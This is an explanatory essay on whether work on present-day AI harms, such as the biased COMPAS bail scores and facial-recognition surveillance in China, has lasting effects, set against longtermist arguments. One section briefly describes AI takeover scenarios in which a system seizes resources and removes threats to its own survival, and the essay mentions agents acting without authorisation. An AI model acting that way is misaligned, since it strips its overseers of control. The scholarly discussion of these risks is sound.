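# Does Work on Present-Day AI Issues Matter for the Long-Run Future?

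## What counts as a present-day AI issue and as lasting impact

A present-day AI issue is a problem that comes from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as algorithmic bias, surveillance or job loss. Other researchers in the same field study advanced AI, meaning systems much more capable than today's that can do most human intellectual work or more. Some of these researchers judge all work on AI by its effect on the long-run future, which begins about a century from now and extends for millions of years or more. They doubt that fixing today's systems changes much by that measure. Their critics reply that today's AI can have lasting effects on society, that work on it prepares people for stronger systems, or that long-run effect is the wrong measure.

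### What one repaired score would change

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of offending again. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) at the American newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges in the next two years. The county uses the score mainly to decide who goes free before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the program had rated 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new offence in two years (45%) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new offence (23%).

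If a team fixed the score so that this mistake was no more common for black defendants than for white ones, about 380 fewer people would have a wrong rating, based on those counts.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also disputed it. Higher-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. But 51% of all black defendants in the sample reoffended, compared with 39% of all white defendants. When rates differ this much, no imperfect score can give both groups equally reliable high ratings and equal false positive and false negative rates. The team would have to choose which kind of fairness it wanted, and we can assume for the sake of argument that it chose well.

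The effect of the team's repair after ten years is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and that difference can shrink quickly. The nearest evidence comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* follows the results through more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had gone by the start of 2016 because judges had drifted back to their old habits. Stevenson also found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she allowed for regional trends. The parallel is loose because Kentucky adopted a tool and the imagined team repairs one, but a repair would also have no effect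 on the decisions of judges who ignore the score.

Federal prisons offer an example of how a correction might last longer. The US Justice Department uses a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of returning to crime. After scholars and advocates complained, the department planned changes to reduce the tool's racial disparities, according to WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released*. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the department to review, validate and publish the tool every year. This has not fixed the problem, since a review for the National Institute of Justice still found that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. But the yearly reviews must continue for as long as the law stands, and a correction that is reviewed every year is more likely to last a decade than one that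 depends on judges' habits.

After a hundred years, the software will presumably be gone, along with nearly everyone it scored. Any remaining effect of the repair would have to come through something else, such as a court ruling that later courts follow, a habit of auditing such programs in public, or the different lives of children whose parents kept their jobs because they weren't jailed. The COMPAS data provide no evidence about how strong these effects would be. A million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and even a strong legal tradition seems unlikely to preserve an effect for that long. For the repair to make a predictable difference then, it would have to have helped move the world into a state that sustains itself.

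### Why anyone asks about a million years

The interest in such long timescales comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. The usual argument is that if all human lives count equally, future lives arguably count as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them. None of this is specific to AI, and parts of it date back at least to 1928, when the economist Frank Ramsey was working out how much a society should save for later generations.

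Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a programme has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the death of all eight billion people alive. Its expected value is 8,000 lives, or more than a million if we also count a trillion people who would be born later if extinction were prevented. By comparison, 380 corrected ratings in one Florida county look very small. But the calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and the one-in-a-million probability here is invented. Nobody can work out such a probability for a real programme from a record of past cases.

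Existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an irreversible outcome about as bad, dominate these sums as much because of their permanence as their size. Extinction can't be undone, whereas a county can correct a bad score the next year. So a longtermist who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone will give that risk attention even if the probability is small and the date distant.

### Presentists and futurists

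Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists claim that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists claim it should go to AI that could one day transform the world. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, admits that he is generalising and that some experts accept both claims.

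In his account, the futurists came first. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion", and he added the condition that they be docile enough to tell people how to control them. Human-level AI did not arrive when predicted. Most researchers turned to narrow systems, and talking about thinking machines could damage a researcher's reputation. This changed in the 2010s. Deep learning, the training of large layered networks on data, began to produce systems that companies could sell, which made present-day issues pressing and grand predictions seem less far-fetched. At nearly the same time, in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose sober tone led people to consider the extinction scenario seriously.

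Critics responded quickly. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that such warnings distracted from discrimination by systems already in use. One of her examples was the biased scoring of defendants, for which she drew on the investigation by Angwin and colleagues, so COMPAS has been part of this debate from early on. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had already compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, cited a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and suggested that anything more than 25 years off could wait. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, author of *Life 3.0* (2017), took the other side in their books, which present the problems of advanced AI as far larger than the near-term ones.

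Crawford, Ng and Etzioni are usually grouped together, but someone could accept any one of their objections and reject the other two. Crawford's is about who is being hurt now, Ng's is that nobody can do useful work on something so uncertain, and Etzioni's is about timing.

Baum has a good explanation of why the camps talk past each other. Presentists start from a kind of AI, the kind that exists, and ask what it does to society. Futurists of the longtermist sort start from a kind of effect, a change in the whole course of civilisation, and ask what could bring it about. AI enters their thinking only because it might. In their scheme advanced AI therefore competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, and biased scores were never in the running. (Baum describes another sort of futurist, who simply finds general machine intelligence the grandest problem in computer science. The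 long-run future has little to do with that.)

### Two labels, four dimensions

If three critics of "long-term" worries can mean three different things, the label is doing too much work. This is the complaint of Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, who went through the definitions in circulation and found four dimensions mixed together in them:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern current AI systems, or much more advanced ones?
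- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future?
- **Certainty:** does it concern well-understood problems, or speculative ones?
- **Extremity:** does it take in effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

All four are matters of degree. Writers switch between them without saying so, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. A problem that today's AI has already started and that will last three centuries is near-term by Brundage's definition, which doesn't take duration into account.

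Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two possible meanings of "near" and "long", and certainty and extremity as reasons a researcher might prefer one kind of question to another. These reasons conflict, since the largest possible effects of AI also tend to be the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this conflict may be a central cause of the split. GCRI's later summary of Baum's work, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, is consistent with this view. It counts six dimensions, adding calendar years and urgency among others, and reports that discussions of near-term AI tend to stress feasibility and certainty, while discussions of long-term AI stress capability and impact.

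This confusion has harmed the debate. Etzioni's survey was about when superhuman AI would arrive. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument never relied on its arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it is to work on the risk today, which a survey about dates hardly addresses.

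Some of the differences between researchers are moral and have nothing to do with AI. Some may believe that we owe more to people now alive, or that the worst-off come first, and either belief can lead to work on present-day issues regardless of what is true about the long-run future. Others choose that work because they think advanced AI is far off or too hard to predict, or because they think the stakes of today's problems are as high as any to come. Only people who hold this last view must show that present-day issues are as serious as the worst cases that concern longtermists.

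### The corner under dispute

Prunkl and Whittlestone also plot capabilities against impacts on a grid, which is their most useful device for the question of lasting effects. Capabilities range from current AI to much more advanced AI, and impacts range from immediate to far in the future.

Futurists focus on advanced AI with long-lived impacts, for which the standard example is human extinction. Advanced AI with short-lived impacts gets little discussion, but an example would be a very capable system that runs a country's hospitals and fails for a week. Current AI with short-lived impacts would include a biased score that a county uses for five years and then replaces. For current AI with long-lived impacts, Prunkl and Whittlestone raise two possible examples as questions. They ask whether injustices that algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how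 the changes that data-hungry AI is making to privacy norms will matter in the long term. They place most of their own research in this category because others have neglected it.

The criticism that present-day work matters little in the long run is about current AI with short-lived impacts. Hardly anyone would deny that a permanent effect of today's AI would matter, but the critics doubt that there are many such effects. Baum himself allows that present cases of racial bias may have limited long-term effect. The reply to the critics starts with the claim that some issues classed as short-lived are long-lived. The grid can't be used to settle this disagreement. COMPAS, for example, belongs under short-lived impacts if wrongful detentions leave no trace after a generation or two, and under long-lived impacts if they help to entrench a racial hierarchy.

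The grid's term "long-lived" has no agreed length. Prunkl and Whittlestone write of "very long-lasting" consequences without saying how long they last. Most historians would call an injustice that persisted for eighty years long-lived, yet it would end before the long-run future begins. Much of the apparent disagreement may arise because one side is thinking in decades and the other in millennia.

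The other caution is that the grid sorts issues, whereas people who choose a career or make a grant are choosing between kinds of work, and work on an issue can have a more or less lasting effect than the issue itself. A project may do nothing to change a harm that lasts for centuries, while a team that repairs a short-lived harm may leave behind methods or institutions that prove useful for much stronger systems. Baum's proposals for joint work are based on the hope of this second outcome.

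The line between current and advanced AI also moves over time. Brundage's definition of long-term issues compares future systems with AI as "it is today", so what counts as long-term depends on when the definition is applied. Baum wrote in 2018 that long-term AI may one day become near-term AI. By late 2026, present-day issues include AI agents that act without authorisation, which was once a standard long-term concern and clearly derives from Good's worry about whether machines would be docile. A general claim that present-day AI issues have no lasting importance therefore covers more issues in 2026 than it did in 2018, and evidence about biased bail scores supports only part of it.

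## The case that work on present-day AI issues has little lasting effect

Longtermists who doubt the value of something like the COMPAS repair can set out their case in six premises:

1. Future people count as much as people alive now.
2. There may be vastly many future people.
3. The effects of most actions wash out. That is, the effects that anyone could predict fade until, far enough ahead, they make no expected difference.
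4. A few persistent states are exceptions. A persistent state is a condition of the world that tends to last very long once the world enters it, and extinction is the clearest case.
5. Advanced AI could bring about a persistent state.
6. Most present-day AI issues could not.

Proponents of this view conclude that work on most present-day AI issues does little for the long-run future, and that people who care about that future should work on advanced AI instead.

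Part of this conclusion is factual. Whether repairing a score makes a predictable difference in a million years doesn't depend on what anyone owes the people living then. The claims about future people explain why a longtermist cares whether it does, and the claim about advanced AI gives her something else to work on.

### Who makes the argument

Baum's 2018 paper makes most of this argument using racial bias as an example. Baum discusses Crawford's complaint about biased scoring of defendants and remarks that the public is concerned with how bias affects people today, not with long-term outcomes for humanity. He says that today's racial bias may turn out to matter little in the long run, particularly when compared with a future AI that transforms the world. He extends the point to most, if not all, other near-term AI issues. He admits that this can seem harsh. He also finds it ironic, because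 people oppose racial bias on the principle that all lives count equally, and longtermists pass over it by applying the same principle to future lives.

Baum is describing how longtermists reason, and he says he is advocating neither faction. He claims only that the long-term effect may be limited, and he offers no evidence about how long the effects of racial bias last.

Longtermist philosophers tend to argue at a more general level. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risks should be "a dominant consideration" whenever we act from an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote this sentence and point out that he reached it without any figures for what risk reduction achieves per dollar. The sentence implies that bail scores are a very low priority, though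 it doesn't mention AI. Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is even further from the subject. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, summarise his argument as a claim that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

Greaves and MacAskill come closer in a remark about malaria. They use distributing insecticide-treated bednets as their standard for the best that money can do in the near term. They allow that bednets might also be the best way to improve the far future, but think this unlikely because it would be, in a phrase they take from another writer, a "surprising and suspicious convergence". The same suspicion applies to work on present-day AI issues. Hardly anyone started fixing bail scores for the sake of people a million years from now, so it would be a coincidence if fixing them were the best way to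 help those people. But an action can fall well short of the best and still have lasting effects, and Greaves and MacAskill say they do not think near-term benefits are small in absolute terms.

### How many future people there may be

The premise that vastly many people could live in the future doesn't depend on space colonies. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. Our World in Data calculates that if the population settles at 11 billion and people live to 88 on average, 100 trillion people will live during the remaining 800,000 years. That is roughly 12,500 for every person alive today.

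Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of the expected number of future people, and 100 trillion is the most cautious. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion, and they think even this is too low. The estimates differ so much because a small chance of a very large population can greatly raise the expected number. Suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, but gives a 1% chance to a trillion people per century for 100 million years. That 1% chance multiplies the expected number by about a hundred, whereas a 50% chance of no future people would only halve it. So the larger estimates depend mostly on unlikely scenarios, such as the settlement of other star systems or the creation of conscious digital minds. They are also based on little research. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry supplied the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill use, and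 found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives.

The argument about AI doesn't require a trillion trillion future people. With 100 trillion, a permanent effect already far outweighs a temporary one of the same yearly size.

### What it means for effects to wash out

Greaves and MacAskill define the "washing-out hypothesis" as the claim that the expected difference between two available actions shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects mostly decide which is better. They accept that this is true of some decisions. They present it as a natural reason to doubt strong longtermism altogether. The defender of the six premises is therefore using a claim from longtermism's opponents and adding exceptions to it.

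The word "expected" matters here because the actual effects of a bail decision probably never stop. A man who is released instead of jailed meets different people and may have different children. After enough centuries, much of the population may consist of people who would not otherwise have existed. But nobody could have predicted whether these changes would be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill therefore reject the hypothesis as a claim about what actually happens, but find it much more plausible as a claim about what people can foresee when they choose.

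A predictable, lasting difference is also easy to make if it doesn't have to be important. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will very likely still be in a million years. Tarsney uses the example to show that sceptics about lasting effects doubt that anyone can make a difference that is both lasting and important. An earlier draft (Tarsney 2020) calls one version of this doubt "Weak Attractors". Suppose that a campaign makes it much more likely that political institutions a hundred years from now are just. On this view, so many other events will affect institutions over the next million years that the campaign will no longer change the odds.

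The evidence for this kind of fading is indirect. In Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasting, experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead, though Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. The claim about a million years is therefore an extrapolation from decades, which seems reasonable because it's hard to see why prediction in general would get easier further into the future.

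How fast an effect fades also depends on whether anything reverses it. In Kentucky, judges drifted back to their old habits after the 2011 law. But suppose a society's moral values rise or fall at random in each generation, with no tendency to return to any particular level. A reform that raises them by one step then leaves the expected level one step higher in every later generation than it would otherwise have been, however far the actual level moves. Tarsney mentions this possibility but sets it aside to focus on persistent states.

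This is a gap in the argument against present-day AI work, because the effect in the random case doesn't fade in expectation and doesn't require a persistent state. A defender would have to say that norms about fairness or privacy behave like the Kentucky judges, or that values can only move within limits, in which case repeated random moves would eventually erase the extra step.

### Persistent states and how AI could lead to one

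Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state as a range of possible conditions that the world, once within it, can be expected not to leave for an extremely long time. People may be able to make a lasting difference if there are at least two such states of different value, the world is in neither but may soon settle into one, and something they do now changes which one that is likely to be.

Extinction fits this definition best, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival fits it less well, though Greaves and MacAskill also count it as persistent because they expect humanity to last a very long time despite the risks it faces. That expectation is wrong if the risks stay high for many centuries.

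They describe two ways advanced AI could lead to a persistent state. In a takeover, an AI system improves itself until it is far more capable than people, then seizes resources and removes threats to its survival, because both help with whatever goals it has. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian government is the first to build such a system and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before he dies, the leader hands power to an AI that shares his goals, never ages and can copy itself indefinitely. Either arrangement could last as long as civilisation does.

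Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, a figure they regard as very conservative. Both numbers are opinions, so they show little more than that informed people take the possibility seriously.

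A biased bail score looks different, because a county can correct or replace it, and the same seems true of an unsafe product or a wrong medical recommendation. Surveillance is harder to dismiss, because the AI police in the entrenchment story are a stronger form of tools that governments already have. Agents that act without authorisation are harder still to dismiss, because a takeover would begin with that behaviour. The sixth premise is only about "most" issues, so these exceptions don't refute it. But that claim is narrower than what people usually mean when they say that present-day AI issues don't matter in the long run.

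### Tarsney's model

Tarsney's model estimates how long an effect must last to outweigh a good near-term use of money. His published version, like the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is public health programmes in the developing world, which would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health. He bases this figure on vitamin A supplements, which save a life for about 3,000 dollars, and counts each life as 30 years. The other is research on preventing pandemics, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives.

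The research makes a difference only until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event" cancels its effect. A later war or disease may destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters in expectation whether the research succeeded.

The 2020 draft gives the expected value of the long-term option, L, as

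$$EV(L) = p \times \int_{0}^{t_f} \big(v_e + v_s\, n((t - t_l)s)\big)\, e^{-rt}\, dt$$

where:

- $p$ is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years;
- $t$ is the time in years after those thousand years, and $t_f$ is when the universe can no longer support intelligent life;
- $v_e$ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, and $v_s$ is its yearly value around each settled star;
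- $n$ is the number of stars that people have reached if settlement starts at time $t_l$ and spreads at speed $s$;
- $r$ is the expected number of nullifying events per year, so that $e^{-rt}$ is the chance that none has happened by time $t$.

The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that no nullifying event has happened shrinks exponentially. The exponential decline always outweighs the growth eventually, but if $r$ is small, this may take tens of millions of years.

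Tarsney chose most of his inputs to be hard on longtermism. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so $p$ comes to 2 in 100 trillion. With these inputs the published version puts the break-even point at an $r$ of about 0.000135, or 1 nullifying event every 7,400 years. If such events are rarer than that, the pandemic research has the higher expected value. (The draft's threshold was about 0.000182, because it compared the research with cash transfers worth only 3,000 life years.)

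The result is extremely sensitive to $r$. In the draft, the research is worth about a thousandth as much as the cash transfers if $r$ is 1 in 1,000 a year, 11 times as much if it is 1 in 10,000, and about 110,000 times as much if it is 1 in 100,000. Tarsney is fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that they would hardly matter before the last stars burn out. For the same reason, believing that we are in great danger can weaken the longtermist case. *High risk, low reward* argues that high existential risk significantly reduces the value of lowering that risk, because people who survive one catastrophe may soon face another.

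Most of the value near the threshold comes from settling space. The draft assumes that people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now, travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and end up with 300 million inhabitants around an average star. If people never settled other stars and the draft's other numbers stayed the same, nullifying events would have to be rarer than about 1 in 25 million years for the research to match the cash transfers.

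Tarsney says that the model also applies to attempts to make lasting improvements in political institutions or moral values, so it can be applied to a rule against biased scoring. Far more events can cancel the effect of such a rule than the effect of avoiding extinction. A legislature may repeal it, the state that enforces it may collapse, or courts may stop using scores. Even if such an event happened only once a century on average, the chance that the rule would still make a difference after a thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000. At Tarsney's break-even rate for such events, the chance would be 87%.

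Work can do good and still have no lasting effect if someone else would have done it later. If another team would have repaired the score in 2035 anyway, a repair in 2026 gains only nine years of fairer ratings. Greaves and Tarsney make a similar point about economic growth. If welfare on Earth will eventually level off, faster growth brings people to the same level sooner, and the gain stays limited however long the future is. Much work on present-day AI may be like this, especially where the fault is obvious and the people it harms have lawyers.

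### When a fading effect is worth most in the far future

So far the argument looks strong for bail scores. But even if an effect will almost certainly fade, most of its expected value can come from the small chance that it lasts.

Suppose the repair produces a benefit of *b* in its first year, and this benefit halves every ten years. The total is 10*b* divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 14.4*b*, and half of it arrives in the first decade. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that the benefit continues at full strength for a million years, perhaps because the repair sets a legal precedent that later societies keep. That chance has an expected value of 100*b*, about seven times the value of the fading benefit. The two would be equal if the chance were about 1 in 70,000.

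To dismiss the repair, a longtermist therefore has to show that lasting effects are extremely improbable, that nobody can predict whether they would be good or bad, or that competing work has larger lasting effects. Showing that the repair's effects fade, even 99.99% of the time, is not enough.

Nobody can measure whether the chance of something like this is above or below 1 in 70,000. Greaves and Tarsney sensibly suggest that, when probabilities are this uncertain, we start out fairly confident that any single choice barely affects the odds of different long-term outcomes, and revise that view very little on weak evidence. This approach probably puts the chance well below 1 in 70,000 for one county's score, but the result is much less clear for a national law on automated decisions. A longtermist who relies on an increase of 2 in 100 trillion in humanity's chance of survival cannot consistently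 reject a chance of 1 in 70,000 merely because it is small.

She would do better to dispute the million-year duration. Suppose that even a well-entrenched legal principle has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending in any given year. It will then last 10,000 years on average, and the 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming entrenched adds only *b* to the total, not 100*b*. To equal the fading benefit, the chance of becoming entrenched would have to be about 1 in 700. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that repairing a bail score has a 1-in-700 chance of starting a tradition that lasts twice as long as recorded history.

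It is also unclear whether the lasting effect would be good or bad. A fairer score might lead courts to trust such programs permanently, including later ones that do great harm. If the chance of a lasting harm of the same size is 1 in 12,000, the 100*b* shrinks to about 17*b*, and if it is 1 in 10,000, nothing remains. The near-term benefit is unaffected, since people who are no longer wrongly rated as high risk are better off whatever happens later. Greaves and Tarsney describe the same difficulty with economic growth, where there are reasons to think that faster growth now would be good in the long run and reasons to think it would be bad. They doubt that these reasons cancel exactly. A small difference therefore probably remains, but this doesn't help someone who can't tell whether it is good or bad.

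The calculation for the repair leaves out the cost and value of alternative work. A lasting benefit of 100*b* may still be tiny compared with a small reduction in the risk of extinction, because *b* is the benefit to a few hundred people in one county. This is probably the longtermist's best reply, but it would show only that other work does more for the long-run future, not whether the repair does a little or a lot.

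### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Whether work on present-day AI can have lasting value is part of a wider question, which is how many ways there are to improve the far future at all. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two answers. According to minimal longtermism, it is extremely important for the sake of the far future that certain key people direct significantly more resources to a few technological existential risks, such as those from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. According to expansive longtermism, these risks are only the clearest examples among a great variety of ways to improve the far future. The two views differ in three dimensions:

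| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Perhaps only fairly direct work on technological existential risks | Many and varied |
| Decisions | Those of philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, and some policymakers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Resources | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Still true if more than 50% of world GDP goes to the far future |

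Greaves and Tarsney think that expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are significantly less robust and more speculative than the usual argument for longtermism. They assume the usual argument is right and assess only how far it extends.

Of the candidates Greaves and Tarsney consider, two do fairly well: investing money for altruists to spend in the distant future, and promoting the settlement of space. Improving moral values or political institutions does worse. Motivated and talented people have been trying to change both for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, so one more effort may add little. Unlike extinction, an improvement also has no clear mechanism that would make it last, and any estimate of the value of such work depends heavily on subjective probabilities. Greaves and Tarsney end up "very uncertain" about it. A norm against biased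 scoring or a law that protects privacy is this kind of improvement, so their doubts support the sixth premise.

The evidence for minimal longtermism supports this case only up to a point. Minimal longtermism is the claim that work on certain risks is extremely important. It is compatible with the view that nothing else can improve the far future, but doesn't include it. Someone who argues that present-day AI work has little lasting effect needs that further claim, and the better evidence for minimal longtermism is not evidence for it.

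Greaves and Tarsney also interpret work on existential risk quite broadly. They see a highly plausible case for giving higher priority to some indirect measures, and say that work to improve forecasting and strengthen health systems still has too few resources. They presume that better decisions by powerful institutions would reduce technological risks. By this standard, a government office set up to audit bail scores could have long-run value if it later helped to control dangerous AI systems, even if the scores themselves were forgotten.

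The argument applies only to some decisions. It is aimed at people who are free to choose among causes, such as a donor or a graduate who could work on either kind of AI problem. Greaves and Tarsney give the example of a transport minister, who can't take money from urban transport and donate it to AI safety research because higher authorities or the courts would stop her. An official who runs a county's pretrial services is in the same position. She can repair the risk score, replace it or leave it alone, and minimal longtermism gives her no reason to leave it alone.

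An expansive longtermist would say that the far future matters even for the county official's decisions, and Greaves and Tarsney construct an argument for this view, which they call "Many Levers". Economic growth, education, norms of tolerance and the relative power of states all probably make some difference to the far future, and nearly every choice affects at least one of them slightly. Bias and surveillance plausibly affect norms and the balance of power. But if even the choice of what to eat for breakfast has long-run importance, as this argument implies, then long-run importance does not set bail scores apart from other issues. Greaves and Tarsney find the reasoning suggestive but inconclusive, since the far-future effects of ordinary choices may be too weak and indirect to outweigh their near-term effects.

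The amount of money at stake depends on how much more good risk reduction does than the best near-term spending, and longtermists' estimates of this differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Greaves and Tarsney consider a simplified case in which the world can spend only on present consumption or on reducing existential risk, both have diminishing returns, and risk reduction currently gets 0.001% of GDP. If an extra dollar for risk reduction now does 10 times as much good as a dollar for the world's poorest people, the best level of spending on risk reduction is about 0.25% of GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. At the lower ratio, even a longtermist who accepts all six premises would soon have no reason to move more money away from near-term causes.

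## The case that harms from present-day AI can be lasting

The most direct reply to the longtermist is to deny her sixth premise. Some problems with today's AI might themselves bring about a persistent state, whether or not advanced AI ever arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone leave open whether injustices from current algorithms could become irreversible, but the COMPAS example suggests what would have to be true for that to happen.

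Suppose a biased risk score keeps a man in jail before his trial. He loses his job, his family becomes poorer, and his son is more likely to be arrested. The son's arrest then enters the records that a company uses to build a later score, which rates young men from the same neighbourhood as high risk. The harm can therefore outlive the original software, but how long it lasts depends on how much of the disadvantage each generation passes on. If each passes on half, about 6% remains after four generations, or roughly a century. If each passes on 90%, about two thirds remains after a century, but only about 1.5% after a thousand years. The harm is permanent only if each generation passes on all of the disadvantage or more, and nobody intervenes. ProPublica followed defendants in Broward County for two years, which is far too short to show how much disadvantage passes from one generation to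 the next.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, searched the literature for ways in which AI could change the chance of a global catastrophe or extinction, make the world persistently better or worse, or cause lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely for some feature of society. They sorted these effects into five areas: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how a society produces information and decides what to believe) and values. AI could do lasting good in all five, for instance by helping to eliminate diseases, but they are concerned that the way people are developing and using it could do lasting harm. They also argue that AI doesn't need general human-level intelligence to have many of these effects. They don't estimate probabilities, so each case is only as strong as its least plausible step.

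### Harms that lead to a catastrophe

AI tools already speed up biological research. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may help researchers find treatments. Similar tools could make it easier for people with little expertise to design a dangerous pathogen. For the harm to be lasting, someone would have to make and release the pathogen, health authorities would have to fail to contain it, and the pandemic would have to leave humanity extinct or permanently worse off.

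That last step is the weakest. Clarke and Whittlestone's example of a global catastrophe is a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. Even 500 million deaths would be about 6% of the world's population, and the survivors might well recover. And faster science does lasting harm only if dangerous discoveries arrive before the defences against them. If AI sped up both equally, it would mostly make the same events happen sooner.

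In the area of cooperation, the main worry is war. An automated detection system could give a false warning of incoming missiles. If the other side's systems also act quickly, commanders have less time to check the warning and may launch before anyone finds the mistake. A nuclear war could do permanent damage, but the claim that automation makes a mistaken launch more likely is doubtful. Governments have strong reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Clarke and Whittlestone answer that people in charge can still decide badly, because automation makes events faster and more complex. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much automation adds to the existing risk of nuclear war.

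Today's AI systems could cause lasting harm in either area even if they are soon replaced. For example, an army might replace a faulty warning program after five years, but a war that the program caused in its third year could still have permanent effects.

But a longtermist can accept all this without changing her mind very much. Engineered diseases and nuclear weapons are already on the minimal longtermist's short list of risks, so she would count work on these uses of AI as work on existential risk. Her opponent needs evidence from the other three areas to show that bias, surveillance or job loss matter in the long run.

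### Facial recognition and protest in China

Clarke and Whittlestone describe several ways AI could concentrate power. Firms with more data and computing power build better products, win more customers and so collect more data. Automation could move income from workers to the owners of AI systems. Governments can use AI to watch their citizens more closely and at lower cost. Clarke and Whittlestone admit there is little analysis of how long any of these effects would last.

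The best evidence that harms from present-day AI can be lasting is about surveillance. The harm could become lasting if police bought facial recognition and used it to identify protesters, people then protested less, and the government therefore stayed in power longer, until nobody could remove it.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested the early steps in China. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, and examined almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, public security agencies bought from firms that make facial-recognition AI. After unrest in an area, the local agencies bought more of this technology, with most of the increase coming in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images.

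Whether the purchases worked is harder to find out. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so the places with the most facial recognition could also have the most protests even if it were very effective. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by looking at weather that makes unrest more likely, since the police can't influence the weather. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already built up more facial recognition for public security than it did elsewhere. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no such difference. This is good evidence that the technology itself suppressed unrest, and that the prefectures weren't just richer or better run.

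Spending on repression also improved the technology. Two years after a firm won its first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other: unrest leads the government to buy AI tools, the purchases lead to better tools, and these help keep the regime in power.

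They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and they say other features of autocracy, such as the danger that the state will seize a successful firm, could offset the effect.

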